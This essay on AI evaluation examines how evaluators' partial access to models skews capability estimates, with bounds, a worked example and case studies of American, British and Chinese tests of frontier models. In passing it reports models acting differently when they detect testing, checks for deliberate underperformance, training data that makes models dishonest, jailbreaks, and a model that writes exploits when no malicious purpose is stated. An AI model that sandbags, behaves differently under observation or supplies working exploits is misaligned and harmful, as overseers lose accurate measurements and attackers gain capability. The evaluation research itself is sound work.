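# Judging AI Systems from the Models That Evaluators Can Reach

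## What evaluators can reach, and what follows from a partial view

AI evaluation tests what AI systems can do, how reliably they do it and what harm they could cause. Developers test their own models before release, and since 2023 governments and independent organisations have also built testing programmes. The results of these tests inform decisions about whether a company should release a model or a public body should buy it.

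An official involved in such a decision has to say what AI systems can do, or how dangerous they are, but she can test only some of them. Some belong to foreign companies, and others run only inside the company that built them or are available to outsiders for just a few days before release. The target population is all the systems her conclusion has to cover, while the accessible sample is the systems, versions and settings she can test.

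The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains that a study has internal validity if its findings are credible for whatever it studied, and external validity if they carry over credibly to the population of interest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies external validity to AI, recommending that each study state which AI systems its findings cover and what further evidence would extend them to others, because a result from one model version may not hold for a different model.

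### Models, versions and depths of access

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Developers distribute their models in two main ways. Anyone can download the weights (the numbers adjusted during training) of an open-weight model, such as those released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and run or modify the model. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, keeps the weights and gives outsiders access through a chat product or programming interface that it controls.

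A model also changes over time. A company may give evaluators a checkpoint, a version saved at one point in training, some weeks before release and then continue training. Safeguards such as refusal training, filters and monitoring stop the model from giving harmful help. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may well have the knowledge, so an evaluator who wants to measure that knowledge needs a version without the refusals.

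Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Much of it goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps, for instance by running its own code, reading the error message and trying again. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared the strongest models in a basic scaffold with the strongest combinations of model and scaffold on software-engineering problems. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent. The difference had shrunk by the institute's latest tests, but the institute could not determine why.

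Evaluators also differ in how much of a system they see. With black-box access, an evaluator sends questions and reads outputs, as any customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, an evaluator can inspect the model's internal activity and train it further, for example on hacking exercises to see how good at hacking it can become. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses these three levels and treats information about the model and time for testing separately. It reports that external evaluators of closed models often get only black-box access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights, which is one reason so much independent research uses such models.

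### Four kinds of mismatch

The accessible sample can differ from the target population in four ways, and a single evaluation can have all four problems. The British report is a good example because the institute describes limitations openly in the appendix. The institute had tested more than 30 systems over two years.

The most obvious mismatch is that the evaluator tests different models from the ones she wants to judge. The British institute chose frontier models that people were likely to use in high-stakes settings, and added open models where it thought them relevant. Its averages therefore describe the top of the market, and readers can learn little from them about the cheap chatbot on a shop's website.

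An evaluator may also test a version of the right model that differs from the public one. Developers gave the institute access to checkpoints, some of them before release or with different safeguards from the public version. A finding about how easily testers got past the safeguards of such a checkpoint does not automatically apply to the public version.

The institute often could not train the models further, gave them less computing power per answer than they could have used, and did not always build a scaffold to suit the model. It concludes that it may be underestimating the most the models can do.

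Finally, the report covers models released up to October 2025, and developers update models after release. Anyone who cites it in the present tense a year later is applying its findings to models that did not exist when the institute ran its tests.

More time and money can make up for too little effort in an evaluation, and rerunning the tests can update old results, but neither helps when the evaluator cannot access the model.

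### Why the missing models are not a random selection

If chance decided which models evaluators could not reach, the gap would do little harm. The tested models would resemble the untested ones on average, and a large enough sample would represent them all. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random", meaning that the process that hides some outcomes is independent of what those outcomes are. Researchers routinely assume it because it gives them a single number to report. Manski considers it rarely credible for data that do not come from an ideal randomised experiment.

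*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. It reports that developers restrict access for security reasons, since someone might steal the model, copy its abilities or learn how to get round its safeguards. Google supported the study, and companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. But the security concern is real, and it grows with the model's ability. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is worth more to a thief than one that can't, and would do more damage in the wrong hands. The ability an evaluator wants to measure is therefore a reason to deny her access. The best-known example is Anthropic's decision in 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to chosen organisations.

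Cost also limits which models evaluators test. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, notes that outside evaluators will often be short of resources. The cheapest models are the easiest to test in bulk. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) finds that academic papers mostly test models well behind the frontier. It mentions cost and access as possible causes but does not test either.

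Research on AI evaluation has studied this kind of selection mainly where it concerns people. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) considers human raters who drop out of a study because their English is weak. If their English also affects the ratings they would have given, the remaining ratings are misleading. The same problem arises when evaluators can't reach some models because of their dangerous abilities, if those abilities also affect the results the models would have produced.

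The error usually makes AI look weaker than it is, but it can also make AI look stronger. An evaluator who tests only famous frontier models and then describes "the chatbots that people use" will overstate how capable those chatbots are.

### Ten models, six of them within reach

Testing only the models within reach can badly skew an evaluation. In an invented example, ten models have true success rates on some task of 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50, 60, 75 and 90 per cent. The evaluator can reach only the first six, whose mean is 22.5 per cent, while the mean of all ten is 41 per cent. The best model she can test succeeds 35 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the best of all ten.

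Suppose she gives each of the six models its own random draw of 100 questions. Her estimate of the mean is 22.5, with a 95 per cent error bar of about 3.3 points on either side, so she reports a range from 19.2 to 25.8. To make the estimate more precise, she raises the number of questions to 10,000 per model, which shrinks the error bar to a third of a point and the range to 22.2 to 22.8. She now has a very precise estimate of the mean for these six models, but she wanted the true mean, which is 41 and lies outside both ranges.

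Her arithmetic is correct, but it measures one kind of uncertainty, which comes from the choice of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work by the American standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two. The second needs a wider error bar because the benchmark is only a sample. The agency illustrates the method with 22 frontier models, and the error bars concern those 22. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats the questions as a random sample and the models as a fixed list. That is the right choice for ranking the models on the list, but it gives no information about other models.

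Evaluators can also treat the models as a sample. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with six models as a check on its main results, and differences between models accounted for about 36 per cent of the variance in one of its error measures. The paper notes that an estimate of that variance from six models is very imprecise. For the invented six, the standard formula gives an error bar of about 9.8 points, and a range from 12.7 to 32.3. This reflects the uncertainty better than an error bar of a third of a point, but the range still excludes 41. The formula assumes that the six models were drawn at random, when in fact evaluators could not reach the four best.

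Manski distinguishes these two problems. Statistical imprecision shrinks as the sample grows, but an identification problem remains even with unlimited data of the same kind, and only better data or an added assumption can reduce it. When outcomes are missing, he first asks what follows without any assumption about them. Here the evaluator knows that six of the ten models average 22.5 per cent and that the other four each lie between 0 and 100 per cent. If all four fail every time, the overall mean is 0.6 × 22.5, or 13.5 per cent. If all four succeed every time, it is 13.5 + 40, or 53.5 per cent. The mean therefore lies between 13.5 and 53.5 per cent, an interval 40 points wide because she has not seen 40 per cent of the models. The best model's success rate is at least 35 per cent and could be 100.

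The interval is wide, but unlike the narrower ones, it contains the true value. It also depends on her knowing that exactly four models are hidden. With six hidden models, it would run from 11.25 to 61.25, and evaluators of real systems seldom know how many unreleased models there are.

### One success and many failures

If one model breaks into a computer system in a fair trial, then AI can break into that system, even if every other model fails. If all six reachable models fail, "no model can do it" is still unproved, because the claim also covers four models that nobody has tried. The evaluator in the example could truthfully write that no tested model succeeds in more than half of its attempts. Without the word "tested", the claim would be false, because three of the hidden models succeed more than half the time.

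The same asymmetry exists within one model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. They cite GPT-4 Turbo's results on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software weaknesses, where the model exploited 5 per cent of the flaws of one common type. When another team, Project Naptime, put the same model into a new scaffold, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them given several attempts.

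*Declare and Justify* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, lists conditions that must hold before a model's failure on a test can support the claim that it lacks a dangerous ability. The evaluators must have thought of every route by which the model could do harm. A model that fails the practice tasks must also be unable to do the real, harder ones. The elicitation must also have been good enough to bring out the model's abilities. One might add that the model must have been trying. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for models that reasoned about deliberately underperforming. It found none, although in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently.

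A test that fails to elicit harm can still be informative, although the argument, read strictly, would make it worthless. Barnett and Thiergart themselves allow an exception for misuse by people, where the evaluator need not find the model's true limit and only has to be better at eliciting harm than the attackers are. If a team has a version without refusals, can train it further, and still gets nothing dangerous out of it, the team has learned something about what amateurs will manage. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that the evaluations of 2024 met this condition, and they point out that the evaluator's advantage disappears once the weights are public. When the condition is met, though, failure to elicit harm does support a limited claim of safety. That claim covers only the model the team tested, not the four hidden models, from which nobody has tried and failed to elicit harm.

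Successes also need checking. The model may have seen the test questions in its training data, or the grader may have erred, and a break-in on a simplified practice network is weaker evidence than one on a defended network. Once an evaluator has settled these doubts, a single success is enough to show that the capability exists.

### The best model or the typical one

How much it matters that an official cannot evaluate the best models depends on what the official wants to know. Questions of risk often concern the maximum. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will use the best model he can get, and he will try more than once. At a success rate of 35 per cent, ten independent attempts give a 98.7 per cent chance of at least one success. The mean of 22.5 does not measure the risk from this criminal.

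Questions about products more often concern the typical case. A hospital choosing a chatbot to book appointments needs to know how it will respond to ordinary messages from patients, and another model's record score in a research scaffold is irrelevant. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends different test designs for these two purposes. Evaluators looking for the upper bound of a capability may have to change the prompts from run to run until the model no longer refuses or misinterprets the task, while those judging a customer service tool should imitate real use as closely as is practical.

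The division is rough, because some questions of risk are about typical behaviour, such as how often a popular chatbot gives bad medical advice. The relevant maximum also depends on the threat. For an outside criminal, it is the best model he can reach, which excludes a model on a company's own servers unless he steals it. But that hidden model matters a great deal to anyone who worries about theft, about what the company might do with it, or about what it might do on its own.

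### What can fill the gap

An official can rarely give a minister only a range of 13.5 to 53.5, so she will add assumptions to narrow it. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility," the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the inference. The ten models can illustrate this. For the trend in the table below, suppose they came out one at a time, from weakest to strongest.

| Assumption about the four unseen models | Mean of all ten (%) | Best of all ten (%) |
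|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 to 53.5 | 35 to 100 |
| Each is at least as good as the best tested model | 27.5 to 53.5 | 35 to 100 |
| Each falls within the range of the tested models | 17.5 to 27.5 | 35 |
| Each gains five points on the one before, as the tested models did | 32.5 | 55 |
| True values | 41 | 90 |

The second row assumes that developers hold back their strongest models, which is the only assumption the evaluator has good reason to believe. This doubles the lower bound on the mean but does not help bound the maximum. The next two rows give wrong answers, though they are the short, definite kind that a minister would prefer.

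An evaluator who assumes a stable trend expects unseen models to improve at the same pace as past ones. In the example, the tested models gained exactly five points each time, but the hidden models then gained 15, 10, 15 and 15. The evaluator could not have predicted this change from the six results.

A different assumption is that models are similar. People make it, often without noticing, whenever they test one chatbot and write about "AI". The assumption can greatly narrow an estimate. Manski gives a medical example in which the records of three doctors, taken separately, put their patients' survival rates between 40 and 70 per cent, between 20 and 60, and between 50 and 100. If all three doctors' patients have the same chance of survival, it must lie between 50 and 60 per cent, the only range common to all three. If their chances differ, that narrower range may be wrong for every group.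 Anyone who assumes that AI models are similar has to say in what respect. Two models with equal scores on school mathematics may differ widely in how they handle a week of programming or in what they refuse.

If the lag between open-weight and closed models is stable, outsiders can use the models they can test to infer something about those they cannot. For example, if the lag is six months, an official who tests the best open model in October can infer that some closed model could do as much in April. To say what closed models can do in October, she must either wait six months or assume a pace of progress, which again relies on a stable trend. The lag is also uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute put it at about four months on an index of mainstream benchmarks and about eight on tests that measure how long a task a model can complete. It suggested that developers behind the leaders may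 tune their models more heavily to the popular benchmarks, or that open models have more trouble with long tasks. The gap narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, after which its size depended on the test used.

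## American tests of Chinese models, and Chinese tests of American ones

The US government tests foreign AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai release their weights, so CAISI can run their models without asking for access. Evaluators in China can't do the same with the strongest American models, because these are closed and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China.

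### DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's servers

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in late April 2026. CAISI (2026) tested it within days and published the results on 1 May. The agency ran the weights on cloud servers it controlled, using DeepSeek's recommended settings and the maximum amount of reasoning. Because a set-up error can make a model look weaker than it is, CAISI checked its set-up by rerunning GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported. On tasks where a model has to act, such as repairing software, CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and the same limit on how much text it could read and write.

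The comparison included two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and the small, cheap GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about two months older than V4.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | GPT-5.4 mini (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and doctoral-level science | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
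| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | no result | 63 | 79 |
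| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Breaking into practice systems | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |

DeepSeek came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on the first six benchmarks and trailed it by 33 to 39 points on the last three. The cyber figure is the least certain, because CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of the challenges and used a statistical model to estimate its score on the full set.

### From scores to months

CAISI used the same kind of model to turn all these percentages into a single score. Item response theory comes from the study of exams, where it estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats the AI models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability of success is

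p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

When a model's ability, θ, equals a task's difficulty, δ, the model succeeds half the time. If p is the probability of success, the odds, p divided by 1 − p, equal exp(θ − δ), so a given gain in ability multiplies the odds on every task by the same factor. A gain of 1.1 triples the odds and equals 200 points on CAISI's published scale. The agency fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260.

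If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1, and every 200 points triples those odds. Opus 4.6 is 199 points higher, so its odds are almost 3 to 1 and it succeeds about 75 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 is 460 points higher, or 2.3 steps of 200, so its odds are 3 to the power of 2.3, about 12.5 to 1, and it succeeds about 93 per cent of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek solves once in ten tries, GPT-5.5 would succeed in nearly six. But if DeepSeek solves a task 95 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 can lead by less than five percentage points, which is one reason the mathematics scores are so close.

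CAISI estimates the lag in months by plotting each model's score against its release date and fitting one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The lag is the time since the American line was at the Chinese model's score. For V4 it is about eight months, which goes back to the release of GPT-5.

If GPT-5 scores about 800, as this implies, the American frontier gained 460 points in eight months, or about 57 a month. The 95 per cent error bar on V4's score is 28 points on either side, equal to only about half a month of progress at that rate. The method's assumptions raise more doubt. It sums up each model's ability in a single number, which suits V4 badly because V4 beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests but loses to it by 17 points on abstract reasoning. It also assumes that a model's abilities first existed on its release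 date, although companies may hold models back for different lengths of time.

The pace of progress also varies. On these figures, scores rose by about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, and by about 260 in the two or three months from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. This doesn't affect a lag measured against past models, but it does affect a forecast. A Chinese model will match GPT-5.5 in December 2026 only if Chinese developers cover those 460 points as fast as American ones did.

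### Two months or eight

On CAISI's benchmarks, V4 is roughly as capable as GPT-5, which had been out for eight months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, according to CAISI, V4 is roughly as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had been out for about two months. Both sets of scores may well be correct, since DeepSeek and CAISI used different benchmarks.

CAISI's own table can support either conclusion. On the first six benchmarks, DeepSeek is level with Opus 4.6, a model two months older, averaging 87.8 per cent to Opus's 87.2. On the last three, DeepSeek averages 40.7 per cent and Opus 4.6 averages 56.3. DeepSeek's report includes none of these three, and it could not have included one of them, PortBench, because CAISI built it and keeps it private.

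CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, included GPT-5's scores on four of the benchmarks that the agency later used to test V4. V4 scored higher than GPT-5 on all four, by 74 to 63 on SWE-Bench Verified and by three to five points on the others. The agency may have changed its set-up between the two evaluations. Still, if V4 is only GPT-5's equal overall, it must have done worse on other benchmarks.

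The benchmarks a developer chooses may make its model look better than it is, for several reasons. The developer can leave out tests on which the model did badly. It can also train the model with popular benchmarks in mind, and the questions in public benchmarks can leak into the training data. Because of this risk of leakage, CAISI describes PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set as uncontaminated. DeepSeek scored 74 per cent on the public software benchmark but 44 on the private one, which looks like evidence of leakage.

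However, GPT-5.4 mini fell just as far, from 73 to 41. Either PortBench is harder, or both models had an advantage on the public tasks. DeepSeek also did badly on the cyber benchmark, which is public. CAISI's results show that the choice of tests matters a great deal, but they can't show how much of the difference comes from leakage and how much from difficulty.

DeepSeek's written claims about V4 were more modest than its benchmarks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire quotes the company's technical paper, which puts V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models and compares it with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap is therefore three to six months, compared with CAISI's estimate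 of eight.

### Objections to the American figures

Outsiders can't check some of the results behind the eight-month figure. They can't inspect PortBench for faulty tasks or for tasks that happen to suit American models. CAISI argues that a test has to stay private to stay out of training data. The agency also committed to the suite before it saw V4's results, so it could not have cherry-picked the benchmarks that V4 failed, although a suite fixed in advance can still be lopsided.

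The weighting is open to a similar objection. CAISI weights five domains equally. Cyber and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each in the table, so each of those benchmarks counts for a fifth of the total, while each of the three mathematics contests counts for a fifteenth. The three benchmarks on which DeepSeek did worst therefore carry half the weight, compared with a third if all nine benchmarks counted equally. CAISI's choice is defensible, since the three mathematics contests measure much the same thing, but a laboratory that wants help with science questions has no reason to adopt it.

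The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while the gap has stayed about constant on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company. Both CAISI and Artificial Analysis put American models ahead.

The suspicion is reasonable. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and McGuire cites V4's lag as a sign that those restrictions are working. But the agency also published results that favour DeepSeek, and anyone with enough hardware can download V4 and repeat the public tests.

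The cost comparison, one of the results favourable to V4, depends largely on which American models are included. CAISI removed every American model that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. Michael Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes V4 as at least four times cheaper than its American competitors.

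CAISI's comparison suits a buyer choosing between two models of similar ability, but a company considering replacing an expensive flagship model would save far more. GPT-5.4 mini seems a fair match in ability, since its overall score is 749 and its error bar overlaps with V4's.

### What a download leaves out

CAISI describes V4 as the most capable Chinese model it has evaluated. It also makes the broader claim that the American frontier leads the Chinese frontier by about eight months. But Chinese companies have closed models too, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao, and presumably unreleased ones. If one of these is stronger than V4, the gap between Chinese and American developers is smaller than eight months, unless American companies are also holding back stronger models.

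The agency also did not test DeepSeek through the company's own service, which is how most people use it. A company can add filters to a model it hosts, or run a different version from the one it published. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, states that the agency queried neither Z.ai's nor DeepSeek's own service, and warns that tests there could give different results, above all on security and safeguards. CAISI's results therefore apply to a business that runs the weights itself, and are weaker evidence about DeepSeek's app.

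Results also depend on the language of the test. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, so a tester who used only English would have missed most of the censorship. In its joint report on Chinese models that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found more broadly that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

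### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

CAISI began this series in September 2025 with a report on DeepSeek's models. In December it followed with an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which it found to be only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi's results showed much the same pattern as V4's later did. Kimi scored 93 per cent on the SMT mathematics contest, against GPT-5's 92, but only 40 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, against GPT-5's 73.5.

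In July 2026 CAISI reported on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on cyber tasks, implying lags of about six and four months respectively.

Part of the two-month drop in the lag since V4 may come from CAISI's changes to its test suite. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had one of its worst results, and added ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark. Across the eight benchmarks used for both models, GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other on all but the older cyber set, where GLM-5.2 scored 39 and V4 an estimated 32.

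The GLM-5.2 report also shows how much elicitation can affect scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. CAISI used versions of the American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that filters would not block the cyber tasks. The public can't get these versions. All the models kept the refusals that their developers had trained into them, including GLM-5.2, whose refusals can be removed by anyone who has the weights.

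In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how the request was framed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked for working exploits for software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. An evaluator who ran only the first test would have thought the model much safer than it is. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

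CAISI could not yet download Kimi K3 when it tested the model. Moonshot AI released K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The British and American institutes ran only a few cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, so its error bar is wider than the other models'.

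Each ExploitBench task gives the model a flaw in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21 earlier that month, so small differences on this benchmark are not very reliable. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 never achieved it, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

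The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, which matters more for assessing risk than its average does. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the result does not extend to well-guarded networks.

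### Evaluators in China

Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that describes itself as an independent social enterprise, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its first report, which Concordia summarised in *10 key insights*, covered the third quarter of 2025 and models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia scored the models on capability and safety in four areas (cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control) and gave them a risk index for each.

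The highest risk index rose in all four areas over the year, by 17 per cent for chemical risks and by 50 per cent for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in every area. They were also the only families that always scored above 80 on a test of resistance to 31 jailbreak methods. DeepSeek's models became riskier and then less risky, while loss-of-control risk rose sharply in models from the American company xAI.

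Concordia has ties to the Chinese industry. It published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with staff from Z.ai. But two American companies came out best in its tests, which is evidence against a bias towards Chinese developers.

The more serious problem is that *10 key insights* doesn't explain how Concordia accessed the American models. If Concordia used the developers' ordinary services, the low risk index describes each product with its safeguards on, and can't show what the same model would do for someone who had stolen the weights or for the company's own staff.

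Safeguards can also make a model look less capable, because a refusal counts as a failure. Concordia's highest reported score on CyBench, the hacking benchmark, is 40 per cent. A few months later, CAISI got 73.5 per cent from GPT-5 on the same benchmark. Concordia tested GPT-5 on biology but may not have run it on CyBench. If it did, GPT-5 scored at most 40 per cent, little more than half of CAISI's result. Refusals could explain such a gap, but so could a weaker scaffold, a smaller budget or a different selection of tasks.

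Concordia also found that open-weight and closed models were generally on a par in capability and safety, although the very best were mostly closed. This is compatible with CAISI's finding of a large American lead, because CAISI compares the best models on each side, while Concordia describes the field as a whole.

The platform has continued since then. According to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, by May 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and by August risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia had launched a second version of the platform in July, so some of the increase may come from new tests, as may also happen when CAISI changes its test suite.

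Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a more experimental series of reports. The February 2026 edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), lists 13 models that were available by the end of January. Eight are Chinese. The five American ones are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Gemma 3, a small open-weight model from Google. The laboratory calls the selection diverse and representative, and the models do vary widely in size and include both open and closed ones. But the list has no DeepSeek model, although the accompanying text says it does, and its only Anthropic model is Sonnet 4.5, even though the stronger Opus 4.5 was already out.

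These gaps matter for the laboratory's general conclusions. On hacking challenges, Liu and colleagues found a "distinct capability ceiling". The models solved easy and medium tasks quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering, and they rarely recovered from their own errors. Five months later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step network attack, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. The tasks differ, so the British and American results don't refute the Shanghai ones, but they do show that the ceiling applied to 13 models in one set-up rather than to AI in general.

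Some of the laboratory's other experiments depend less on having the newest American model. Liu and colleagues found that if 1 to 5 per cent of a model's training examples are flawed, it can become dishonest on unrelated subjects. This kind of experiment requires training the model further, which is easy with downloaded weights but possible with a closed model only if its developer allows it. Tests of persuasion and of whether a model can copy itself to another machine need only a working connection to the model. Other Chinese bodies are also building tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, sets out a benchmark for frontier risks.

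Evaluators in China can lose even their connection to an American model. According to the news digest X-Risk Daily (2026), the US Commerce Department invoked export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic end all foreign use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time. American evaluators don't face this risk with China's open-weight releases, because CAISI can keep and rerun any weights it has downloaded, whatever Beijing or the developer later decides.

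## How far open models trail closed ones: the British cyber tests

Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and test it for years, but the most capable models are closed. If open models always caught up with closed ones after a known delay, evaluators could use that delay to learn about one group from the other. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to measure the delay for hacking. Its first public analysis of the question, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, appeared on 17 July 2026.

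AISI thinks of the delay as time for defenders to prepare. Those with access to a strong closed model can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers get an open model that is as good.

### Seventy tasks and a simulated network

AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. The results therefore cover only the strongest open-weight models.

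AISI has 96 "narrow" tasks, each of which tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled software does. It used 70 of them here so that it could compare the new models with older ones. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen of the 70 suit someone technical who knows little about security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 require three to ten years' experience and eight require more than ten. A model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

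AISI also used the 32-step simulated company network that Kimi K3 attacked later that month. The network has about 20 machines, and each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both models did worse on the network. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5.

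AISI sums this up as a lag of four to seven months, but DeepSeek's result on the network implies a longer one. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before DeepSeek V4-Pro and was not the best closed model for hacking even at its own release, so closed models had passed DeepSeek's level more than seven months before V4-Pro came out.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats the network as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks, although results on the others were broadly similar. Measuring the lag in months also makes a small shortfall look large. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ten weeks apart, so an open model that just fails to match Opus 4.6 can be counted as ten weeks further behind than one that matches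 it.

Open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by six to ten months, according to AISI's unpublished internal tests. The gap has clearly shrunk on the narrow tasks, where the lags are now four and five months. It is doubtful whether it has shrunk on the network, since GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months there is within that earlier range.

### What AISI did with the weights

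An evaluator who has a model's weights can run it on her own machines and keep her test questions secret from its developer. She can also train the model further or remove its refusals, which would require the developer's permission if the model were closed.

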